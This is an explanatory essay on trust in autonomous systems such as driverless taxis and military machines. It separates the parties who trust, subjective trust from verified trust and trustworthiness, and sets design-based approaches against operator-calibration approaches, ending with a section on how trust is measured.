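# Whose Trust Counts in Human-Autonomy Systems: The Trusting Party, Felt and Verified Trust, and the Dispute over Built-In Trust

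## What trust means here, and who is asked to trust

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses among actions within set limits, without step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, naval machines that search for mines, and warehouse robots that fetch goods. The machine and the people who operate, command or supervise it together make up a human-autonomy system. For at least a decade, officials, engineers and researchers have said that such systems will achieve little unless people trust them, but they have meant quite different things by trust. Razin and Alexander's *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for people who test military systems, reports more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

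Some of that confusion clears once one asks who is doing the trusting.

### A driverless taxi and the people around it

A driverless taxi service in a large city has several trusting parties, meaning people or bodies whose trust is in question. A remote operator helps when a car meets something it cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way up a street. A fleet manager decides when the cars go out, to which districts and in what weather. A regulator licenses the service and can take the licence away. Passengers ride in the cars. Other road users (drivers, cyclists and pedestrians) share the street with the cars, though nobody asked for their consent. Each of these parties supposedly "must trust" the taxi.

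For a passenger, trust means being willing to get into the vehicle. She risks her own safety on one trip, based on earlier rides, friends' stories and the company's brand. She can take the bus instead if she has doubts.

Many times a shift, the remote operator faces a narrower question, which is whether the car has perceived the street correctly and will use advice sensibly. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, so each agent has to depend on many cars that nobody is watching. The company also said that these agents do not steer or drive. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle. An operator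 who can only advise the car needs to trust it more than one who can drive it remotely.

The fleet manager cares less about one car at one junction than about the whole fleet over a month. The manager has to estimate how often cars will stall in rain and what a collision would cost, and decide whether to keep the cars in tonight. The regulator has to defend a decision before a legislature or a court, where a good feeling about the cars doesn't help. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides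 in every market. These two decisions, one by a regulator and one by a fleet operator, stopped freeway trips for every passenger, including those who trusted the cars completely.

Other road users don't choose to use the taxi, but their trust shows in how they move around it. A cyclist will pull out in front of the car or hang back, depending on whether they expect it to yield. Tate (2021) makes this point about self-driving cars generally in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*: their safety depends heavily on how surrounding drivers behave, which depends in turn on what those drivers expect the car to do. The public may also be judging whether to trust the company's account of its product, and better braking would not resolve doubts about that. After an inquiry into remote assistance, Senator Markey's office wrote that the public "may be rightfully skeptical" that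 Tesla's robotaxis are truly autonomous and do not quietly depend on remote staff.

Five parties is a simplification. For a self-driving personal car, Tate also lists federal, state and local governments, insurers, consumer groups, and the firms that develop, sell and maintain the vehicles. He observed that a vendor wants to know that the product will make money and that the liability is bearable, which is also a kind of confidence.

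### Subjective trust and reliance

Researchers who study trust in AI cite two definitions more than any others. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, which is about people at work, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

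The definition applies only when something is at stake. An engineer who watches a car circle an empty track from behind a barrier has nothing to lose, so she does not need to trust it. Predictability is also not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but Mayer and colleagues point out that this makes employees less willing to bring it. A taxi that brakes hard for every plastic bag is similarly predictable without giving passengers a reason to trust it. The definition also requires the trusting party to see the trustee as acting with volition. Whether a car qualifies is debatable, and some writers conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

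The other definition comes from research on automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, while reliance, the act of depending on the system, is a behavior.

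People may trust a system without relying on it. Operators may trust an automated aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't fully trust. A remote operator with a queue of waiting cars may approve a plan she has doubts about, and a passenger at two in the morning may ride in a taxi that frightens him because he has no other way home. Waymo's figure of over 400,000 rides a week is therefore a measure of reliance. Inferring trust from it would require further evidence, such as a survey or a look at what riders do when they have a choice.

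In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that these two definitions describe successive steps. They start with a driver who claims to trust her navigation system but stays on her usual route. In their model, she has formed an attitude about how likely the system is to get her to work on time. She compares that with what she expects to happen if she ignores the system, and the result is a yes-or-no intention, meaning she is either willing to follow the suggested route or not. Lee and See call the attitude "trust", while Mayer and colleagues use the word for the willingness. A driver can consistently think well of the navigation system and still decline to follow it because she thinks even better of the interstate.

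From here on, subjective trust means an attitude, a party's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. This definition combines the two steps, which loses little here because both are states of mind rather than acts, though anyone designing an experiment would want to keep them separate.

### Trustworthiness and objective trust

A system's trustworthiness is how far people would be right to depend on it for a given use. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI, and found that authors often fail to separate trust from trustworthiness. Neither guarantees the other, since people trust some systems that do not deserve it and refuse to trust some that do.

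Tate's definition of trustworthiness has three conditions: the system dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, it dependably does nothing undesirable when they use it correctly, and the people who are to work with it will dependably use it correctly. The last condition is the one engineers are most likely to miss. A self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then suddenly needs him to act decisively fails this condition, however good its software, because people are very bad at monitoring a task in which they have no part. In Tate's other example, software for reading medical scans improved physicians' detection of cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection rates. Under this definition, the taxi's trustworthiness depends partly on the remote operator's workload and the layout of her screen.

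A system's trustworthiness also varies with its use. Razin and Alexander stress that the trusting party's goals, the operating environment and the level of risk all affect it. The same taxi may be trustworthy on dry city streets at low speed but untrustworthy on a freeway with closed lanes.

Putting subjective trust and trustworthiness together gives four combinations, for which Wisniewski and colleagues supply the names.

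| | The taxi is trustworthy for this use | The taxi is not trustworthy for this use |
|---|---|---|
| **The party trusts it** | Appropriate trust: a passenger rides across town on streets that the car handles well. | Inappropriate trust: a remote operator approves a car's plan for a work zone that the car has misread. |
| **The party does not trust it** | Inappropriate distrust: a fleet manager keeps the cars in during light rain that gives them no trouble. | Appropriate distrust: a regulator bars from the freeway cars that cannot cope with lane closures. |

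People can trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A campaign to raise trust would have helped in the mills but made things worse on the ship, so many researchers aim instead for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness.

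Wisniewski and colleagues argue that whether a party should trust a system depends on the alternative as well as the system, which qualifies the table. A driver may be right to trust a mediocre navigation aid when a crash has blocked every lane ahead, but not when the road is clear.

Officials also use "trust" to mean objective trust, which is confidence justified by evidence that others can check. It isn't an attitude, so whether a licensing official has it doesn't depend on whether they love the taxis or hate being in cars. Objective trust also differs from trustworthiness. Tate draws a comparison with early civil engineering, when building a bridge was often easier than knowing how much weight it would support. The bridge had a certain strength all along, but nobody had justified confidence in it until somebody established that strength. Similarly, a taxi fleet with excellent driving but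 no records could be trustworthy without anyone having objective trust in it.

Tate defines assurance under a heading that includes the phrase "Justified Objective Trust." He considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. Later in the paper, however, he writes that no objective trust will be the same for all observers. The two statements are compatible if everyone has the same evidence but each party decides how much is enough, though such trust is less objective than the term suggests.

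### How official language ran the parties together

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, made trust the central issue of its summer study on autonomy. In the executive summary, the Board calls it essential to establish a system's trustworthiness at design time and to provide ways of assessing how that trustworthiness varies once the system is running. The Board considers this essential for operators and commanders, and also for "designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers, and the American public."

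The sentence lists seven parties and offers them all the same remedy, without acknowledging that they need different things. An operator can use an indicator that shows when a machine is outside its limits, but a lawmaker voting on a budget cannot, and most of the public will never see one. The Board did distinguish trustworthiness from trust, and it warned that both over-trust and under-trust would lead to misuse of these systems.

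In a June 2021 speech to a symposium on AI, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, distinguished more finely between who must trust and what they must trust. The Department of Defense's official report of the speech, *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, reports her as saying that operators must come to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders the legal, ethical and moral foundations of explainable AI (AI whose workings people can follow), and the American people the values that the department has integrated into each application. In the taxi service, the remote operator trusts the car's reading of the junction, the fleet manager trusts that sending the car out is lawful and defensible, and the city trusts the company's priorities. A year of braking data would directly help the operator judge the car's reading but would hardly help the city judge the company's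 priorities.

General Clarke did not keep to this distinction on the symposium's second day. JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021), an account by the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, reports that he advised the department to embrace explainable AI because understanding how algorithms work would build trust with both operators and the American public. Companies also group different trusting parties together. Aurora (2026), a developer of self-driving technology, told Senator Markey that it was proud of the trust it had built with its stakeholders, among whom it listed government leaders, regulators and first responders. A regulator who has read Aurora's safety data and a firefighter who has to approach one of its stopped vehicles at night would presumably have different reasons for trusting the company.

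Mayer and colleagues described this hazard in 1995. They said that when writers don't specify who trusts whom or what, the referents and the levels of analysis tend to shift during the argument.

### Tate's three claims, and the positions in dispute

David Tate wrote his 2021 paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit corporation that runs research centers for the US government, as part of a project on testing autonomous systems. He argues that discussions of trust should specify whose trust is in question, because different parties make different decisions and need different evidence. They should also specify whether the trust is subjective, such as an operator's inclination to rely on a machine, or objective, such as an authority's justified confidence in it. Tate objects to saying that developers can build trust in, because this treats trust as a property that design and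 testing could give the machine.

Tate tried the approach on a 2020 passage in which Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that the goal of military testing is to build trust with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who delegates tasks to it. He objected that these are two separate needs. The commander needs assurance, while the Pentagon wants the operator to rely on the system appropriately, which depends on interface design, training and familiarity as well as on test results.

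Tate holds one of four positions on trust. Engineers and executives who speak of built-in trust hold that it comes from the design, and that people will trust a system that is transparent, reliable and well tested. Many human-factors researchers start from the operator and want that person's trust to match what the system can do. Tate and others start from the authority that must permit the system's use, and would give that authority an assurance case, which is a written argument backed by evidence. A fourth group holds that the real object of trust is the people and institutions that build, run and answer for the machine, rather than the machine itself.

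These positions differ on three questions. Whose trust does a system need, and whose prevails when the parties disagree? Does good design produce trust? And can anyone verify that a system is trustworthy in a way that doesn't depend on who is judging?

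## The case for designing trust into the system

Engineers who want to build trust into autonomous systems can point to computer security, which seems to have done something similar. For decades, the field has used "trusted" to describe a kind of system, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

### The trusted systems of computer security

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, commonly called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. Military computers held files at several levels of classification and served people with different clearances, so buyers needed to know which products would keep secret files from people not cleared to read them. The Orange Book set out a scale from class D, for minimal protection, to class A1. Higher classes required more security features and more evidence that the features worked. At class C2,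 a system had to identify each user individually and record security-relevant actions. At A1, the developer also had to write a mathematically precise specification of the design and show by formal argument that it was consistent with the security policy. Government evaluators then examined products against the criteria.

The criteria use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. One example is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides which program may open which file. A bug in a word processor might destroy someone's letter, but a bug in the kernel might let an uncleared user read everything on the disk. The kernel is therefore a trusted component and the word processor isn't. Administrators who think the kernel is badly written still have to trust it in this sense, because its failure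 would break the security of the whole machine. The label "trusted" is therefore closer to a warning than to praise, and it gives designers a reason to keep the trusted part small enough to examine thoroughly.

Engineers still use the word in much this way. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022) credits a 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues with a formal definition of trust for computing, in which one system depends on another and accepts that the other is dependable. The definition covers dependence between two machines, neither of which has attitudes, and does not require the acceptance to be wise. In slides for a defense conference, Winstead quotes a warning from a report on secure systems that people may trust something merely "because you have no alternative."

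A trusted component is one that people rely on, and a high Orange Book class supports objective trust in the whole product, but neither involves subjective trust.

The lesson for designers of autonomous systems is to plan for trust from the start. A developer who wanted one of the highest classes had to organize the product around a small security core from the beginning, and could hardly extract one from a large operating system that was already finished. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators had an exact policy to check against, such as a rule that no user may read a file above her clearance, and nobody has a comparably exact rule for driving well through a work zone.

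### The Trust V

Executives have embraced the idea. Tate quotes Colin Parris, chief technology officer of GE Digital, who wrote in 2019 that none of the potential of autonomous systems matters "unless you have built-in trust." Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2017* (2017) reports a more practical version from Anthony Jones, an engineer at a US Navy systems center. He said that during the design phase, developers should build in what users need to trust an autonomous platform, rather than look for ways to add it later.

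Gari Palmer, Anne Selwyn and Dan Zwillinger, of the defense contractor Raytheon, worked out how developers might build trust into a system. Their chapter in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016), starts from the adage that nobody can test quality into a product, so engineers have to build it in. An inspector at the end of a production line can reject a bad gearbox but can't turn it into a good one. Palmer and colleagues think the same is true of trust. They class it as a non-functional requirement, which describes what a system should be like (easy to maintain, say) rather than what it should do. They cite lists of 56 and 65 such requirements, and remark that they had never seen "trustability" on anyone's list.

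Their method adapts the V-model, a standard picture of how large engineering projects run. Engineers work down the left leg of the V, breaking a system's purpose into requirements, the requirements into a design and the design into parts. They then work up the right leg, testing the parts, then the assemblies, then the whole system against what they wrote on the way down. The Trust V runs alongside this process and requires engineers to build in, on the way down, whatever people will need to judge the system on the way up.

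Palmer and colleagues list 18 "trust dimensions" to work out what people will need. Nine come from research on automation, including reliability, false-alarm rate, understandability, and directability, which is the operator's ability to redirect the system. Eight come from a Pentagon definition of autonomy, including whether the system learns and whether it can work against an adversary. The last is whether the system stays safe when someone combines it with other systems. A project needs only the dimensions that apply to it, so a team building a warehouse robot that faces no adversary can leave out the adversarial one.

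They then fill a large grid with techniques, with one row for each dimension and one column for each stage of a project. The row on uncertainty, for instance, covers whether a system can do its job when the environment differs from what its designers expected. Developers of a driverless taxi could use the techniques in that row at each stage of their project.

Before writing requirements, the engineers simulate the service and predict what might threaten it, such as a flooded underpass or a street closed for a parade. In the requirements, they include measures of effectiveness, so that someone can later check whether trust is rising or falling. They also require a measure of the car's uncertainty and confidence about its surroundings. They may draw dynamic fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures combine and in what order. At the architecture stage, they analyze how reliable the sensors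 are, since bad data makes the car's confidence unreliable.

On the way up, verification checks the car against its written requirements, and validation checks that it does its job where it will operate. Testers can query the car at both stages about what it would do in future scenarios, and validation adds a method for predicting risks. Once the taxi enters service, operators can make the same kinds of query, while software records measures of trust and feeds the results back.

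A technique that Palmer and colleagues call "Semantic Q&A" serves most of the 18 dimensions, both in testing and in operation. A person asks the system why it did something, and it answers in the language of the job. If a self-driving car suddenly changes lanes, its passengers may be frightened, but they will probably be relieved if the car explains that there has been a collision ahead. An answer that cites line 40 of a subroutine would not help them. To give a useful answer, the car needs a record of the reasons behind its requirements, from what the customer asked for down to what the engineers derived from it, and few projects keep such a record in reusable form. Adding the capability to a finished system would probably cost too much. If engineers add it early, testers can use it too, even on components that are not autonomous.

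The comparison with quality works best here, because a team that never wrote down its reasons cannot recover them by adding a screen to the dashboard. Palmer and colleagues would also have engineers write down what a system will *not* do. For example, someone might be more willing to test-ride a driverless car that cannot go faster than five miles an hour, and engineers can include that limit in the requirements like any other.

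Their claim is more modest than their language suggests. In a footnote, they say that systems cannot strictly "have trust" but may be "trustable," and that they will keep the usual phrase anyway. A system that reaches the top of the right leg, they say, should be *capable* of being trusted after enough experience with it. Operational trust, as they call it, begins only when an operator starts to use the system. So designers build in trustability and some means for people to check it. Tate, who quotes their comparison with quality, replies that designers do not yet have methods for engendering trust in advance.

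The grid also has a gap. Palmer and colleagues found no trust-building techniques for the transition step of a project, when a finished system moves to its place of use, though one would expect much of the work of winning users' trust to happen then. Some of their measures are also doubtful. For example, they count the share of time in which an operator chooses not to override the system, which measures reliance rather than trust.

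### Certifiable trust

Even a system that its operators could trust needs someone's permission to operate, and this worried the US Air Force. In 2010 its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, wrote that finding methods to establish "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" was the "single greatest technological barrier" to gaining the advantages of autonomy in the near to middle term. Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) quote him in *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* and try to turn the phrase into a method. Dahm's claim was a judgment about priorities rather than a measurement, but the way authorities certify aviation software makes it easy to understand.

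Existing rules suit software that always behaves the same way. Some military and civilian aviation regulations imply that safety-critical software must be deterministic, meaning that a given input always produces the same output. The coding standards for the Joint Strike Fighter forbid recursion, in which a routine calls itself, and code that can never run. Testers usually examine each component in isolation and test interactions later. Certifiers count on a human pilot to handle anything unforeseen in flight. Software that changes its own parameters as it learns fits none of these rules or practices, and a machine that always needs a human backup loses much of the benefit of autonomy.

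Lyons and colleagues want to keep the existing requirements, but they also want engineers to verify a system's trustworthiness through transparency and then validate it through training. They define transparency as communicating anything about the system or its human partner, not only the machine's reasoning, that helps the two share awareness and intent. They divide transparency into facets and make separate recommendations for designers, testers and users. The table gives a selection.

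| Facet | What the designer should ensure | What the tester should check | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: the system's purpose and priorities | Goal-based behavior is traceable to the code | The style of interaction does not compromise safety | A design that matches the intended use |
| Environment: what it knows of its surroundings | Sensors are accurate across a sample of their stated range | Changes in sensor data match changes in the surroundings | Awareness of how conditions affect what it can do |
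| Task: how it does its job | The system performs effectively | It meets performance standards in varied scenarios | The ability to anticipate its next action |
| Analytic: how it reaches decisions | Its logic is traceable to the code | Its behavior fits its moral programming | Clear reasons for errors |
| Teamwork: who does what | Handovers are traceable to sensor inputs | Handovers come at sensible decision points | A signal when it is safe to take over |

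Lyons and colleagues name a sixth facet, the state of the human partner, but make no recommendations for it. Car navigation already does a little of what the task facet requires. It shows the route and the car's position, and announces that it is recalculating when the driver misses a turn. The analytic facet needs more care, because an operator may have no attention to spare for algorithms during a demanding job. They would teach most of that material in training, and they cite an experiment in which the same explanation from a robot repaired trust only if it came at the right moment.

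They would also use training to validate trustworthiness. The trainee works through scenarios with the machine, at first slowly and with plenty of explanation, and the trainers withdraw the help as she improves. Some scenarios should involve situations the machine handles badly, such as broken communications, conflicting sensor readings, or goals it cannot satisfy together, so that she learns where its competence ends. She could still count as a success if she finished the course trusting the machine less than when she started.

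For systems that keep learning after release, Lyons and colleagues draw on a 2015 Defense Department strategy, which proposed that an autonomous system should keep verifying itself in service. Engineers would encode limits on its behavior as run-time contracts. The system would check its behavior against these limits, change its response to stay within them, and report to the operator. For a delivery drone, a contract might set a minimum height over houses. The approach is appealing because nobody has to predict everything a learning system might do, provided that a simpler check can catch dangerous behavior. But the check can only enforce limits that somebody thought to write down. Nielsen (2018), in *V&V for Autonomous Systems in a Lifecycle Approach to Securing Trust*, likewise spread verification and validation over a system's whole life.

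The name "certifiable trust" is somewhat misleading. An authority could certify that a system's behavior is traceable and that its operators have passed a course, but it could not certify anyone's attitude. Lyons and colleagues themselves quote a National Research Council report that calls verification, validation and certification necessary but not sufficient for stakeholders' trust. Their method also works best for people whom an organization can train, which includes the remote operator of a taxi fleet but not a cyclist riding beside one of the taxis.

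The Pentagon has continued this line of work. In 2023 it set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people and autonomous systems interact. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one Army laboratory's part in the center's work, which was to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons.

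### Standards and their lists of attributes

Standards bodies describe what makes a system trustworthy so that engineers can measure it. ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification from 2022, defines trustworthiness as "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way." *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with many others.

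The last four words exclude the safe taxi fleet that keeps no records, so the definition combines trustworthiness with the evidence for objective trust, two things most writers keep separate. It also lets stakeholders set the expectations. If passengers expect a quick ride and cyclists expect plenty of room, the same taxi may satisfy one group but not the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Such a list is useful because a developer can attach a test to each item. Máté and colleagues suggest the mean time between failures for reliability, simulated attacks for security, and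 a check that the audit trail is complete for accountability. But a list does not resolve conflicts between its items. For example, a taxi that logs every trip in detail is easier to hold to account, but it also collects a lot of information about where its passengers go.

The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels rate systems on two separate dimensions, readiness and trust. A working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office developed the levels and published them in 2022. The group based them on the technology readiness levels, which many agencies use to rate how far a technology has come from a basic idea to proven use. Separating readiness from trust is sensible, since a program office might otherwise treat a mature technology as a trusted one. For example, a system for docking spacecraft could have worked on several missions while its controllers still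 insisted on approving every maneuver. But a trust rating also needs to specify whose trust it measures, since the controllers and the crew on board might rate the same docking system differently.

### Ability and assessability

Máté and colleagues make the most careful current case for this approach. They reviewed 128 works and found no mature, agreed set of measurable characteristics for autonomous systems. They concede, citing Tate, that trust cannot be objectively "built into" a system. But they still treat trustworthiness as a property of the system and divide it into two "pillars" that engineers can specify and evaluate.

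Ability is whether the system dependably does what its makers intend. It comprises validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience. Assessability is whether stakeholders can evaluate that behavior and justify their confidence in it. It comprises transparency, explainability, interpretability and accountability. Most of these properties come from the NIST list. Benevolence, which Palmer and colleagues included among their dimensions, was dropped on the grounds that a machine cannot intend good as people can.

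The pillars concern how a system's behavior relates to its intended behavior, and Máté and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the intention is good. Developers must add privacy, fairness and other ethical concerns to the requirements for each application. A taxi service that deliberately avoided poor districts could score well on both pillars if it did so dependably and openly, unless fairness were a requirement.

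The worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner, some models of which carry cameras for navigation and home monitoring. The first step is to identify the stakeholders and what each of them cares about. Users want the machine to clean well, find its way back to the dock, free itself when it gets stuck, and keep pictures of their home private. They also want a simple status light rather than a detailed log. Certification agencies want documents on the mean time to failure, compliance with an electrical safety standard, a security analysis, and audit trails that show who had access to the data.

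In the second step, the developers adapt the characteristics to the stakeholder. For users, Máté and colleagues remove safety, security and accountability, which they think users of a vacuum cleaner largely don't consider, and add privacy. Resilience now means that the machine copes when someone steps on it or gets it wet. Explainability means that it can explain why it returned to the dock or missed part of a room. In the third step, the developers choose a measurement for each characteristic, such as the share of the floor covered, how often the machine gets stuck, or how well users understand its status messages. Finally, the developers set levels so that buyers can compare products. For example, a vacuum might reach the first level of validity by covering more than 80 percent of the floor and the fourth by covering more than 98 percent.

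It seems odd that the users' list in the example drops security but requires that camera data must not leak, since a leak is very often a failure of security. Users may never think about encryption, but they depend on it. If developers choose characteristics by asking what people have in mind when they trust a product, they may leave out things that make the product deserve that trust. In this example, the separate list for certification agencies makes up for the omission by including security.

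Conceding Tate's point means giving up the claim in the GE slogan but keeping nearly all of the engineering. Developers can still decide early that a car will keep logs, report its own confidence and explain a lane change, and deciding late will still cost them more. But they can't promise that a particular person will trust it.

Makers also cannot build assessability entirely on their own. Máté and colleagues propose measuring explainability and interpretability partly by testing whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do. The same status light might score well with a household of engineers and badly with their neighbors, so a maker would have to test it with the people who will use it. Máté and colleagues acknowledge that measures for assessability are less standardized than those for ability and that the whole model still needs empirical validation. They recommend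 involving stakeholders to check that the scores correlate with perceived trust. Without that check, a maker whose vacuum reached the top level on every characteristic would know that it cleans well and that test users could tell, but would not know whether people trust it.

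## The case for matching the operator's trust to the system

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, treat trust as a state of the operator rather than a feature of the design. They want that trust to be accurate, not necessarily greater.

*A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, separates the person from the machine more plainly than most. It classes competency, which is what the machine can actually do, as an engineering trait that exists whether or not anyone can measure it. Confidence is a human trait that depends only partly on test results. A teenager who grew up with smartphones will probably have more confidence in a self-parking car than a man in his sixties will, though the car parks equally well for both. Calibrated trust, on this account, is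 a status that the system has in people's minds. Engineers can't build a driver's confidence into a car the way they can build in competency.

### Misuse and disuse

Much of the vocabulary for describing poor reliance comes from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguishes several ways of handling automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, in which operators stop monitoring the machine or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Neither term implies bad intent. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system, and the paper-mill operators' rejection of automated controllers was disuse.

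The same paper uses "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating whatever they can without due regard for how people will perform afterward. The operator's job becomes whatever is left over. Such a job can lead the operator into both misuse and disuse.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often outnumber true ones because real faults are rare. Suppose an engine alarm catches 99 percent of dangerous faults and sounds falsely on only 1 percent of checks when the engine is fine. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times in eleven, but will ignore a dangerous fault the other time. A designer who looked only at those two rates would probably overlook how rare faults are and blame the operator.

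The two failures can also occur in the same workforce. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted that earlier research had found that operators often underused automated aids and often relied on them too much.

### One machine, four results

Suppose a coast guard officer has to classify vessels passing through a strait, and a camera system suggests a classification for each one. The system is right 90 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog. The officer, working alone from radar tracks and radio calls, is right 75 percent of the time in any weather. Of every 1,000 vessels, 700 pass in clear weather and 300 in fog.

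| When the officer relies on the machine | Correct in clear weather (of 700) | Correct in fog (of 300) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 630 | 180 | 81% |
| Never | 525 | 225 | 75% |
| Only in clear weather | 630 | 225 | 85.5% |
| Only in fog | 525 | 180 | 70.5% |

The machine is identical in every row, so the spread of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the officer. With the worst policy, she would do better without the machine. A conscientious officer might well adopt that policy, trusting her own judgment on a clear day and turning to the machine when she can't see.

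An officer who never relies on the machine would gain six points if someone persuaded her to always rely on it, but a colleague who relies on it only in clear weather would lose 4.5 points if persuaded to do the same.

The officer's trust in her own judgment also matters. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) cites research by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. If the officer knows the machine's exact accuracy in both kinds of weather but believes that she is right 95 percent of the time, she will never rely on the machine and will score 75 percent, even though her trust in it is accurate.

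The example is simplified. Real operators can combine their own judgment with the machine's, and mistaking a smuggler for a fishing boat may be far worse than the reverse. But it still shows why a test of the machine alone cannot predict how well the operator and machine will perform together.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use the terms calibration (the overall match between trust and capability), resolution, and specificity to describe how well an operator's trust fits the machine.

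A match on average is not enough. An officer who knew only that the machine is right 81 percent of the time overall would be correct. But since 81 is more than 75, she would sensibly always rely on the machine, and would lose the 4.5 points that come from knowing when not to rely on it.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the officer notices that the machine does worse in fog, but puts it at 82 percent in clear weather and 78 percent in fog, a difference of four points when the real difference is 30. Both figures are above her own 75 percent, so she still relies on the machine in fog.

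Specificity is how closely trust matches the reliability of each part of the machine at each moment. With high functional specificity, the officer might trust the system to detect a vessel but not to classify it. With high temporal specificity, her trust falls when the fog comes in and recovers when it lifts. If her trust follows only the machine's long-run record, it will be too high while the fog lasts.

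An operator needs information to form trust this specific, and Lee and See sort that information into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. The officer might see the machine fail repeatedly in fog, learn that it depends on an ordinary camera, or read that its makers intended it for sunny harbors. Any of these would warn her about fog, and she could know the last two before the machine made any mistakes. Lee and See also report that trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile.

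Peters and Visser think that calibration needs distrust as well as trust. They cite evidence that the two are separate, though related, dimensions, whereas most researchers put them at opposite ends of one scale. An officer could think highly of the camera system and still look for signs that it is wrong today. They argue that to avoid overtrust, she must be able to spot reasons not to rely on the machine, and that being less willing to rely on it will not give her that ability. They describe ways to dampen trust that de Visser and colleagues recommend, such as showing operators examples of failures, the machine's past performance or its known limits. Most sales departments would probably not volunteer to do this.

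### Measuring trust

Researchers must measure an operator's trust to find out whether it matches the machine, but they can't observe an attitude directly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods in use, which rely on self-reports, behavior, or physiological responses. It compares them with the model of trust by Mayer and colleagues, in which only one of six components is trust itself. The others include a person's general tendency to trust, the perceived trustworthiness of the other party, and the risks the person then takes. Researchers who say they have measured trust have often measured one of these other components instead.

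Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, in which people rate statements such as "I trust the system." A questionnaire can capture an operator's view of the machine's abilities, her general tendency to trust, and her attitude, if she is conscious of them. But she may misremember if she fills it in after the shift, and filling it in during the shift interrupts her work. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that many questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about trust as an intention.

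Behavioral measures include how often the operator accepts the machine's advice, how quickly she decides, and whether she hands tasks over to it. They suit real workplaces because they don't interrupt the work, and they capture the risks people actually take. But they can't distinguish an officer who believes the machine from one who accepts its advice because other vessels are waiting.

Physiological measures include skin conductance, brain activity, heart rate and gaze. They can track an operator from moment to moment without questioning her, though most need special equipment. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, lower skin conductance tends to accompany greater trust in automation. It also suggests lower mental load and emotional arousal. A quiet shift presumably lowers both too, so a low reading may not reflect trust.

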